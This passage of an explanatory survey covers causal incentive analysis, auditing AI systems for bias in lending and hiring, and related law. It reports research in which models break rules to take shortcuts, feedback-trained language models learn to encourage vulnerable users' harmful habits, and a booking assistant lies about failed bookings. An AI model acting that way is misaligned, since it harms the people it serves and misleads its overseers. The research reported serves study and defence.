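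Raising the stakes made no difference either. If a model weighed the value of completing the task against a fixed penalty for breaking rules, higher stakes should have led to more shortcuts. But the stakes were only described in a prompt, and the counts are too small to reveal a modest effect.

Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In a follow-up, the Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, although the shortcut remained just as useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that results in the blocked condition also depend on whether a model can carry out the shortcut, and that the tasks are short and simplified.

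### Training on feedback from susceptible users

Those models were given the tasks after they had finished training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when training itself rewards influence over people, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta had trained to be safe, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained it towards the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth.

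In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling or drug use to a chatbot therapist. Some were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit. Others preferred sound advice. The model saw a short description of each user, and the descriptions of gameable users mentioned a trait such as trusting the therapist too readily. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the rest appropriate advice.

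A simple calculation shows why the description matters. Let a harmful reply gain $g$ in ratings from a gameable user and lose $l$ from anyone else. If the model cannot tell users apart, harmful replies pay only when

$$0.02\,g > 0.98\,l,$$

so the gain must be more than 49 times the loss. If the description identifies gameable users, harming them pays whenever $g$ is positive. The description therefore has value of information, and a response incentive on it can arise.

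Williams and colleagues then varied how the model could recognise gameable users, who made up half of all users. In one version, the users' descriptions differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target gameable users even faster than when the descriptions mentioned gullibility. In another version, all users began with identical messages, so the model could identify the gameable ones only from how the conversation went. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

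These results fit the prediction that a well-trained system will use any observation that raises its score. However, in the same project, Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation, where manipulation could in principle pay off more. Harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with training on one or two steps, which they attribute to an unstable training method. A system may therefore appear safe because its training was too weak to find the behaviour that the incentive favours, and better training could remove that protection. Ordinary training has already found multi-step hacks in other work, such as the MONA experiments.

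These experiments used simulated users, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people. The targeting result requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful replies, which is a more plausible assumption.

### Causal knowledge in capable agents

An analyst needs the right causal diagram to predict how even a perfectly trained system will behave. Capable agents may have to learn the causal structure of their surroundings, in which case analysts could get the diagram from them.

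In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that performs well after many different changes to its environment. The agent is told which change has occurred but gets no further training. They prove that if the agent is optimal after every change in a large class, its decisions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of its score. This holds for almost all models, and the only exceptions are finely tuned.

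The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose, for example, that the grade predictor has no information about an applicant, but we tell it that we assign her to school 1 with probability $q$ and otherwise set her grade to 0. Her chance of a high grade is then $0.9q$, so an optimal predictor switches from "low" to "high" when $q$ passes 5/9. Someone who knows only where the switch occurs can calculate the 0.9 from it.

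We can also use the switches to tell which way the arrow between race and school points. If we assign race 1 rather than school 1, the chance of a high grade is $0.74q$, and the switch comes at about $q = 0.68$. If school influenced race instead, assigning race would not affect the grade, so the chance would be $0.5q$ and predicting "high" would never be the better choice.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents that score slightly below the best possible. The error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to that shortfall, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Their example of such an agent is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To assess patients well there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

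The theorem assumes that the decision affects the score only directly, not through other variables. The grade predictor satisfies this assumption, but the recommender does not, because its posts change opinions. The theorem therefore covers no task in which an agent has an instrumental control incentive on anything other than its own score. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this assumption.

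Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, allow actions to change the environment. Their agent accepts goals that consist of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They ask it to achieve either of two incompatible goals, and its choice of action carries information about which is easier. From enough such choices, they estimate the probability $P$ that an action taken in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

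$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an optimal agent with goals of up to 51 steps, a probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within 0.1. If the agent achieves goals only half as often as it could, the error is at most 0.14. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. For a true probability of 0.001, the error bound for the optimal agent is about 0.006, six times the true value. If almost every reader of a political post becomes polarised, the agent may have learned little about the few who stay calm, whom an analyst of the recommender needs to know about.

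Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, its policy gives no information about these probabilities.

Carey gives several reasons why such theorems do not give an auditor the diagram. Present systems can't adapt to every possible change, so they need not have a full causal model. A system that has one may store it across millions of weights, where people cannot easily read or alter it. The 2024 theorem concerns the effects of interventions, while both incentives are defined by comparing what happens with what would have happened under the same noise. As the two models of schooling showed, even complete knowledge of interventions can leave such comparisons undetermined.

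The methods in both papers partly address the point about weights, because they use only the agent's decisions. But they are hard for an auditor to apply. For the 2024 method, the auditor must be able to change every relevant variable, or at least give the agent convincing reports of such changes. The 2025 method assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, but recommender systems don't see their users' opinions directly. Carey suggests testing whether leading systems have causal models at all, as researchers have begun to do with programs that play chess and Othello.

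### Where the agent ends

An analyst who knows every causal fact still has to decide which part of a system to call the agent. In the Q-learning version of the recommender, this choice can turn a means into a side effect. Carey's original example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is about the state of the environment after the agent acts.

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a locked door and can unlock it or wait. It delivers its parcel with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.2 if the door is shut. A Q-learner controlling the robot tries both actions many times, learns an estimate of 0.9 for unlocking and 0.2 for waiting, and picks the action with the higher estimate. We can treat the whole learner as the agent, which scores when it delivers a parcel. Or we can treat only the component that compares the estimates as the agent, in which case its score is the estimate for the action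 it picks.

| | Whole learner | Choosing component |
|---|---|---|
| Score for unlocking | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Score for unlocking if the door were as waiting leaves it | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Instrumental control incentive on the door | Yes | No |
| Action | Unlock | Unlock |

In the second column, the score comes from a stored table, which later changes to the door cannot alter. The instrumental control incentive disappears even though the robot, its training and its behaviour are unchanged, so someone could get a favourable safety report by redrawing the diagram.

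*Discovering Agents* proposes to settle such questions by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

The main example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left and lets the mouse learn this, it goes left. It also changes direction if the ice starts to reverse most of its moves. Because the mouse responds to these changes, its movement is identified as a decision.

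The experimenter tests what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting cheese independent of its position. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. It would still adapt to changes in the cheese even if nothing else depended on getting it, which identifies the cheese as its utility. The full procedure runs such tests on every pair of variables and draws the diagram from the results.

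The corresponding test for the robot is to disconnect the lock, so that unlocking no longer opens the door, and then retrain. The estimate for unlocking falls to 0.2 and the robot no longer has a reason to prefer that action, so its earlier behaviour depended on its power over the door. *Discovering Agents* analyses a similar system, in which a "critic" learns the estimates and an "actor" follows them. Its procedure classifies the two as separate agents with different utilities, so the single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive does not apply to that diagram. A coarser diagram that omits the critic has one agent, with an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

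According to the same work, incentive analysis should be trusted only when no function outside the agent's decisions depends on another function in the model. The narrow diagram of the Q-learner breaks this rule because its score is the learned estimate, which retraining changes whenever the door works differently. The user model learned from past clicks breaks the rule in the same way.

This proposal exposes the misleading diagram, but it still leaves the modeller with choices. The robot's finished policy would keep unlocking a disconnected door, so the test detects an agent only if it includes the training process. The proof that the procedure works also assumes that agents behave optimally after every change, so it still relies on the first assumption. The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the true utility, the procedure labels its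 causes as utilities, and it can merge a person and a robot with a shared utility into one agent. Carey adds that the modeller must still decide which quantities count as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables.

### How often an admitted incentive is present

Even with a correct diagram, the criteria can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one is present. In his 2024 thesis, Carey still considered it an open question how often an incentive that a diagram admits is actually present. The simulations by Ashurst and colleagues measured a different kind of incentive.

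Small calculations suggest that whether trained systems behave as the criteria predict depends on the incentive. For the grade predictor, if each school's share of high grades is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the predictor needs to respond to the school only when one share is above a half and the other below. This happens half the time, so half of these models have a response incentive on high school.

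For the recommender, we draw all four click probabilities at random in the same way. The recommender compares the two combinations of post and opinion that ordinarily occur and picks the post with the higher click probability. There is an instrumental control incentive on opinion if that probability differs from the click probability for the same post when the user holds the opinion the other post would have produced. Two random numbers are almost never exactly equal, so nearly every model has the incentive.

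However, the third number is equally likely to be the highest, the middle or the lowest of the three. If it is the highest, the recommender's effect on opinion reduces its clicks. If it is in the middle, the effect brings extra clicks, but the recommender would choose the same post without the effect. The choice of post depends on the effect only if the third number is the lowest, which happens in a third of models. In 19% of models, the effect changes the click probability by less than 0.1.

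These fractions do not carry over to actual recommenders, because real click rates are not random draws. But they show that an instrumental control incentive can exist in nearly all models of a diagram and still not affect the agent's choice in most of them.

The criteria don't show how large an effect is, because a graph records only whether one variable affects another. Carey notes that many safety questions, such as whether a system obeys a shutdown request, depend on the exact response. He advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. He also points out that an analyst with abundant experimental data might measure the property of interest directly, without needing the graph.

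### Proxies for a missing incentive

Even when an incentive is definitely absent, a system may behave as if it were present. An optimal agent's behaviour depends only on how its score ranks the available decisions. A score that omits a variable can produce the same ranking as one that includes it, if it contains something else that rises and falls with that variable. The robot's table of estimates stands in for the door in this way, as the anger that political posts provoke did for polarisation in an earlier example. After removing an incentive, designers should check whether the new objective still ranks the same decisions highest.

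A model can also target people with a trait when it has no response incentive on that trait, by responding to a proxy. In the experiment with favourite colours, suppose that liking red is correlated with gullibility but not caused by it. Making a user less gullible would not change his favourite colour, so the model would treat him as before. The model then has no response incentive on gullibility, yet it still singles out gullible people for harmful advice. Deleting the description of their character from the inputs would not protect them, because the model would still see their favourite colour.

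Williams and colleagues saw a similar substitution when they tried to correct a booking assistant. Its booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when told of the error, so the model learned to claim it had made the booking. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

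## Auditing a system for dependence on a sensitive attribute

A system may use a proxy for a sensitive attribute when the attribute itself is removed from its inputs, so an audit has to cover both the training task and the trained system's decisions. The causal diagram shows which inputs the task rewards a system for using. Tests then show whether the trained system uses those inputs, or others that it doesn't need.

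As an example, suppose a lender trains a model to approve or refuse small loans. With hypothetical figures, the lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 3 on an unpaid one, so lending is profitable on average only when the chance of repayment is above 75%. Applicants give their income and postcode but not their race.

### Drawing the diagram and checking it

The auditor starts the causal diagram with the decision, the inputs and the score, then adds whatever influences them, recorded or not. The lender's staff suggest that race affects income and postcode, and that income affects repayment. Repayment and the decision determine the profit. The diagram also has arrows from income and postcode to the decision.

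If the staff are right, postcode is non-requisite. Its only connection to repayment is the path postcode ← race → income → repayment, and observing income blocks that path. The lender could delete postcode from the inputs without making its decisions any worse.

Loan records can test this claim, because it implies that applicants with the same income repay equally often whatever their postcode. Suppose the records show these repayment rates:

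| Income | Postcode 0 | Postcode 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 95% |
| Low | 50% | 80% |

The auditor learns that some low-income borrowers repay from family savings, which the form doesn't cover, and that race affects those savings. The corrected diagram includes the missing path race → savings → repayment. Postcode is now requisite because it carries information about race and therefore about savings.

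The table uses the following numbers. Half the applicants have $R=1$ and half have $R=0$. Income is high for 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. Postcode matches race for 90% of each group, and 90% of the first group and 10% of the second have family savings. High-income applicants repay 95% of the time. Low-income applicants repay 93% of the time if their family has savings and 43% if it does not.

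The first diagram could have passed the check and still been wrong, because different diagrams can imply the same independences. The result also depends on who is in the records. If the lender had lent only to people with high incomes, it would have data for only the table's first row, and the mistaken first diagram would have passed.

PyCID, an open-source Python library for building and analysing causal influence diagrams, can automate the graph analysis. Ashurst and colleagues used it to generate their random models and to work through their hiring and music examples. It can find the non-requisite links in a large diagram faster and more reliably than a person tracing paths by hand, but it does not check whether the arrows are correct.

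Language models can now propose the arrows in a causal diagram too. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a task and call PyCID functions to add nodes and arrows. The agent then reasoned from the diagram before acting and revised it as it learned more. They wanted to make agents safer when operating phones or running code. On a set of risky coding tasks, GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method and 31% with an ordinary safety prompt.

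That is evidence that drawing a diagram helps a model identify risks, but not that the diagram's arrows are correct. The method's automatic checker looks for structural faults, such as cycles and disconnected parts, so it would have accepted the lender's first diagram. In a fairness audit, a language model would be most useful for suggesting variables that the staff forgot, such as family savings. Someone would then have to check those suggestions against data.

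### Listing the routes and judging them

In the corrected diagram, both inputs are requisite, so neither is deleted. Race has two paths to the decision, one through income and one through postcode. Savings affect repayment but not the decision, because they are not an input to the model.

The most profitable policy approves all high-income applicants, plus low-income applicants from postcode 1, whose repayment rate of 80% is just above break-even. It approves 97% of applicants with $R=1$ and 37% of those with $R=0$. The diagram alone showed only that race could have a response incentive. In this example it does, so every optimal model is counterfactually unfair.

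Someone now has to judge which routes are acceptable, and the diagram shows some relevant facts. Income affects repayment directly. Postcode has no effect on repayment and is useful to the lender only because it indicates race. Suppose the auditor and the lender agree to accept the route through income and reject the one through postcode.

Even the accepted route needs checking, as Ashurst and colleagues showed with an example about degrees. If the lender drops postcode, the model's best estimate for every low-income applicant is a 60% chance of repayment, 35 points below its estimate for high-income applicants. But low-income applicants with $R=1$ actually repay 88% of the time, only 7 points less often than high-income ones. The other 28 points of their penalty come from averaging them with low-income applicants who lack savings. Low-income applicants with $R=0$ benefit from the same averaging,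 since they repay only 48% of the time.

### Changing the inputs or the objective

The auditor can compare possible redesigns before anyone trains a new model. Each row of the table describes the most profitable model with the inputs listed:

| Inputs | Approved, $R=1$ | Approved, $R=0$ | Profit per applicant | Gain from adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income and postcode | 97% | 37% | 0.43 | 0.05 |
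| Income | 70% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Income and race | 100% | 30% | 0.48 | Already observed |
| Income and savings | 97% | 37% | 0.52 | 0 |

Deleting postcode does the lender little harm and narrows the gap between the groups from 60 points to 40. But it also makes race more useful for the model's predictions, as removing high school did in the grade predictor. Adding an input that tracks race, such as the applicant's first language, could therefore restore the unwanted route from race to the lender's decision.

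Asking about savings is the most profitable option, and it makes both postcode and race useless for predicting repayment. It also produces the same approval rates as the original model, so an auditor could not tell the two apart from approval rates alone. The original model refuses low-income applicants from the wrong postcode, while the new one refuses those without savings. Someone who thinks the difference in savings is itself unjust will object to both.

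The lender could also change the model's objective. If it used predictions to set interest rates instead of refusing people, it could train the model to estimate each applicant's chance of repayment by minimizing squared error. With income and savings as inputs, the average estimate would differ by 31 percentage points between the groups, matching the actual difference in repayment rates. The gap in approval rates is larger, at 60 points, because a yes-or-no decision exaggerates differences in risk.

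These comparisons assume that each model is optimal for its task. They can show that a redesign removes the reason for a dependence, but the trained model might have the dependence anyway.

### Testing the trained model

Suppose the lender trains a model on income, savings and postcode, keeping postcode because the diagram shows that it is now useless. The auditor can run each application twice, changing only the postcode. If any decision changes, the model uses postcode. This test requires the ability to run the model but no causal knowledge. If no decision changes, the model may still use postcode for applications that the auditor didn't try. The lender can rule this out by removing postcode from the model's inputs.

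#### Why swapping a name is not intervening on race

Many audits change the applicant's name instead, choosing names that people associate with different races. In causal terms, this intervenes on the name alone. Suppose the lender's form also asked for a name, and the original model based on income and postcode ignored it. Swapping names would change no decisions, so the lender would pass the audit. But an intervention on race would change income and postcode, and would move the approval rate from 37% to 97%.

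A name swap can also find a gap when the system isn't responding to race itself. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) point out in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that names also suggest social class, which their own name-swapping experiment could not separate from race. A screener that marks down names it associates with poverty would fail the test for that reason. The swap is still a good way to answer the narrower question of whether the system treats the same application differently when the name suggests another race.

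#### Why auditors need the attribute

When a model leaves race out of its inputs, some of its errors can be detected only with data on race. The model that uses only income gives every low-income applicant a 60% chance of repayment. As a group, these applicants repay 60% of the time, so the estimates look accurate. The errors appear only when an auditor separates the applicants by race and finds repayment rates of 88% and 48%.

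Something similar happens with real loans. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform, whose underwriting model uses neither race nor gender. If the platform had priced risk accurately, loans to different groups should have earned similar returns. These are the annual returns they found:

| Borrowers | Annual return |
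|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Men | 8.3% |
| Women | 9.1% |

To find out why, Coots and colleagues trained their own risk model on the platform's inputs. The model underestimated the risk of default for Black borrowers and overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected these errors, and would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised approvals of women by 1.5, so ignoring race and gender had helped one disadvantaged group and hurt another.

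US law stops lenders from asking for these characteristics on such loans, so the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses, and gender from first names. Coots and colleagues warn that such estimates may understate the true disparities. Their test also covers only the pricing of loans the platform made. It would miss a lender that refused some minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly.

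### Language models that screen applicants

The lender's diagram describes a model trained on repayments. A general-purpose language model that screens applications has mostly learned from text and human feedback, so a diagram of the employer's or lender's task doesn't describe what its training rewarded. The diagram can still show which inputs a good screener would need, but auditors have to test the language model to find out what it does with an applicant's name.

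#### Small gaps in plain tests

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of candidates who were identical except for a name typical of Black or White Americans. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real entry-level vacancies. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women.

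More decisions changed than the averages show, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-3.5 Turbo treated the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, treated them differently in 15% of pairs. Race may not explain all of these differences, because swapping one White name for another might also change some decisions, so an auditor should test that too.

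The counts also help an auditor plan a test. If about 6% of pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs roughly 1,100 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gap. An auditor who tested only a hundred applications would usually miss the gap.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, using 40,726 requests. They found no difference between racial groups that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted applicants with Black and White names at rates that differed by 0.2 points, within the margin of error. To check that their method could find bias, they added artificial disparities to the data. The method reliably detected the large ones but not the smallest. In hiring, their results rule out a ranking penalty of the size that earlier work reported in charitable aid, but they don't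 rule one out in lending or triage.

The study also found two ways in which such tests can mislead. A model that was shown four copies of an application under different names and asked what the request was for described a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models ranked all such copies equally, which shows little about how they would rank different candidates. Elsewhere in the study, rewording the instructions seemed to produce a large racial gap. The original samples had given the groups different applications, and the gap disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications across groups.

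*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reached a similar result with four models and 210 résumés. It found little or no bias from names associated with race or ethnicity, or from Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes. When the models compared two résumés, however, the order of presentation significantly changed which one they chose.

#### Larger gaps in realistic prompts

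Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that a model that shows almost no bias in a simple test can still show bias in a more realistic one. All their prompts told the model not to discriminate. With little other context, the gaps in interview rates between demographic groups were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and those for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 6 and 9. Averaged over four wordings of the instruction, the largest gap was 12 points, but some combinations of model, context and wording produced gaps of up to 15. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates.

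The effect was hard to predict. Asking the leading models to reason before answering removed it, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. Removing the diversity language from the company's description made little difference. The models' explanations didn't reveal the effect. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the demographic signals, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

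Removing names would not have been enough. When the researchers added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous résumés, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, such as Howard, over those from mostly White ones, such as Georgetown. An affiliation can signal other things, such as prestige, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

Better evidence comes from the researchers' remedy, which edits the model's internal activity. They compared the average activity for two groups in a separate set of synthetic examples, which gave a direction $u$ of length 1 that distinguishes the groups, and a midpoint $b$ between them. While the model reads an application, the edit replaces each vector of internal activity $v$ with

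$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ extends along $u$. Every application then has the same value, $b$, in that direction. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every case and usually to less than 1. It also reduced the gap linked to colleges, although the researchers had derived the direction from other material. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

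This remedy blocks only the route in which the model infers race from a cue and lets that inference affect the decision. If the lender applied the remedy to a language model that judged applicants by income, race could still affect the decision through income.

#### Evidence from lending

Extra context can reduce bias. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that when mortgage prompts stated the applicant's race, the recommended interest rates generally differed less by race if the prompt gave fuller financial details than if it gave only a credit score. This may be because fuller details give a model less reason to use race as evidence of risk, whereas a description of company culture contains no evidence about the applicant.

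An audit of final decisions can also miss bias at an earlier stage. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents that process mortgage applications, a job that includes identifying payments from abroad in bank statements. The researchers inserted payments that differed only in the sender's name. On average, the models classified payments as foreign more often when the name was non-English than when it was English, by 58.3 percentage points. A redesigned agent reduced the difference to 33.1 points. Applicants who receive payments from people with non-English names could therefore face extra checks, and an auditor who looked only at approvals might never find the cause.

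Decisions that are equal across groups may still be fragile. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found that models' mortgage approvals did not differ between applications with Black and White names, but that strengthening the models' internal signals of race could reverse decisions.

These experiments use different models, prompts and cues, so it is not surprising that their results differ. They suggest that recent models seldom show large gaps when only a name changes in a plain prompt, and that a good result on one prompt is weak evidence about another. An auditor should therefore test the exact prompt, documents and answer format that the employer or lender uses, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

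### Where incentive analysis fits in an audit

*Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes three times when a regulator can examine a system: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Drawing the diagram and comparing redesigns belong to the first stage, when changes are easiest to make, and tests on altered applications belong to the second. Comparisons of repayment or job performance usually have to wait for the third.

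*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) traces an AI system's effects on the world back through its behaviour, its capabilities, and the tools and access it has, to its training, its security and the institutions that govern it. The paper proposes audits at several points in this chain. For the design of a training run, it recommends a risk assessment before training begins and names incentive analysis as one possible method, citing Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper.

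They don't explain how an auditor would do the analysis, and they exclude bias and fairness from their framework, which concerns extreme risks. The idea is easier to try in a fairness audit than in training a very capable general system, because the lender has one decision and a handful of variables, and an auditor can use past loans to find some mistakes in the diagram.

### The law in late 2026

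US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means basing a decision on a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, which means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Coots and colleagues explain that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification in lending. Adding race to the lender's inputs would be disparate treatment, even if it made the estimates more accurate. The gap that postcode creates would raise a question of disparate impact. If the lender chose postcode to track race, it would also risk a claim of disparate treatment.

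The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), has an effective date of 21 July and removes the disparate impact test from the federal credit regulation. The law firm Cooley explains the change in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports that plaintiffs have asked the federal court for the District of Columbia to vacate the rule, and that the lawsuit is pending.

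Disparate-impact claims remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. If our lender offered mortgages, federal law would therefore still allow a claim based on the approval gap, but for an unsecured personal loan, the new rule leaves such a claim to state law.

Employers can face both disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Congress wrote the disparate-impact standard into the statute in 1991, so an agency can't remove it by changing a regulation. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

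These legal tests all differ from a test for a response incentive. A lender that uses only income and savings has a response incentive on race, but it doesn't treat applicants differently because of race, and it could defend the unequal effect on the grounds that income and savings predict repayment.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems and most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. European data protection law restricts the processing of data about racial or ethnic origin, which could prevent the checks that reveal bias. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must limit access to the data, must not pass it to others,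 and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and delaying the rules for high-risk ones, so auditors should check the text in force.

The exception covers detecting and correcting bias, but does not authorise a lender to use race in its decisions. It would let the lender's auditor compare repayment rates by race using recorded data, whereas the US platform had to guess race from surnames and addresses.
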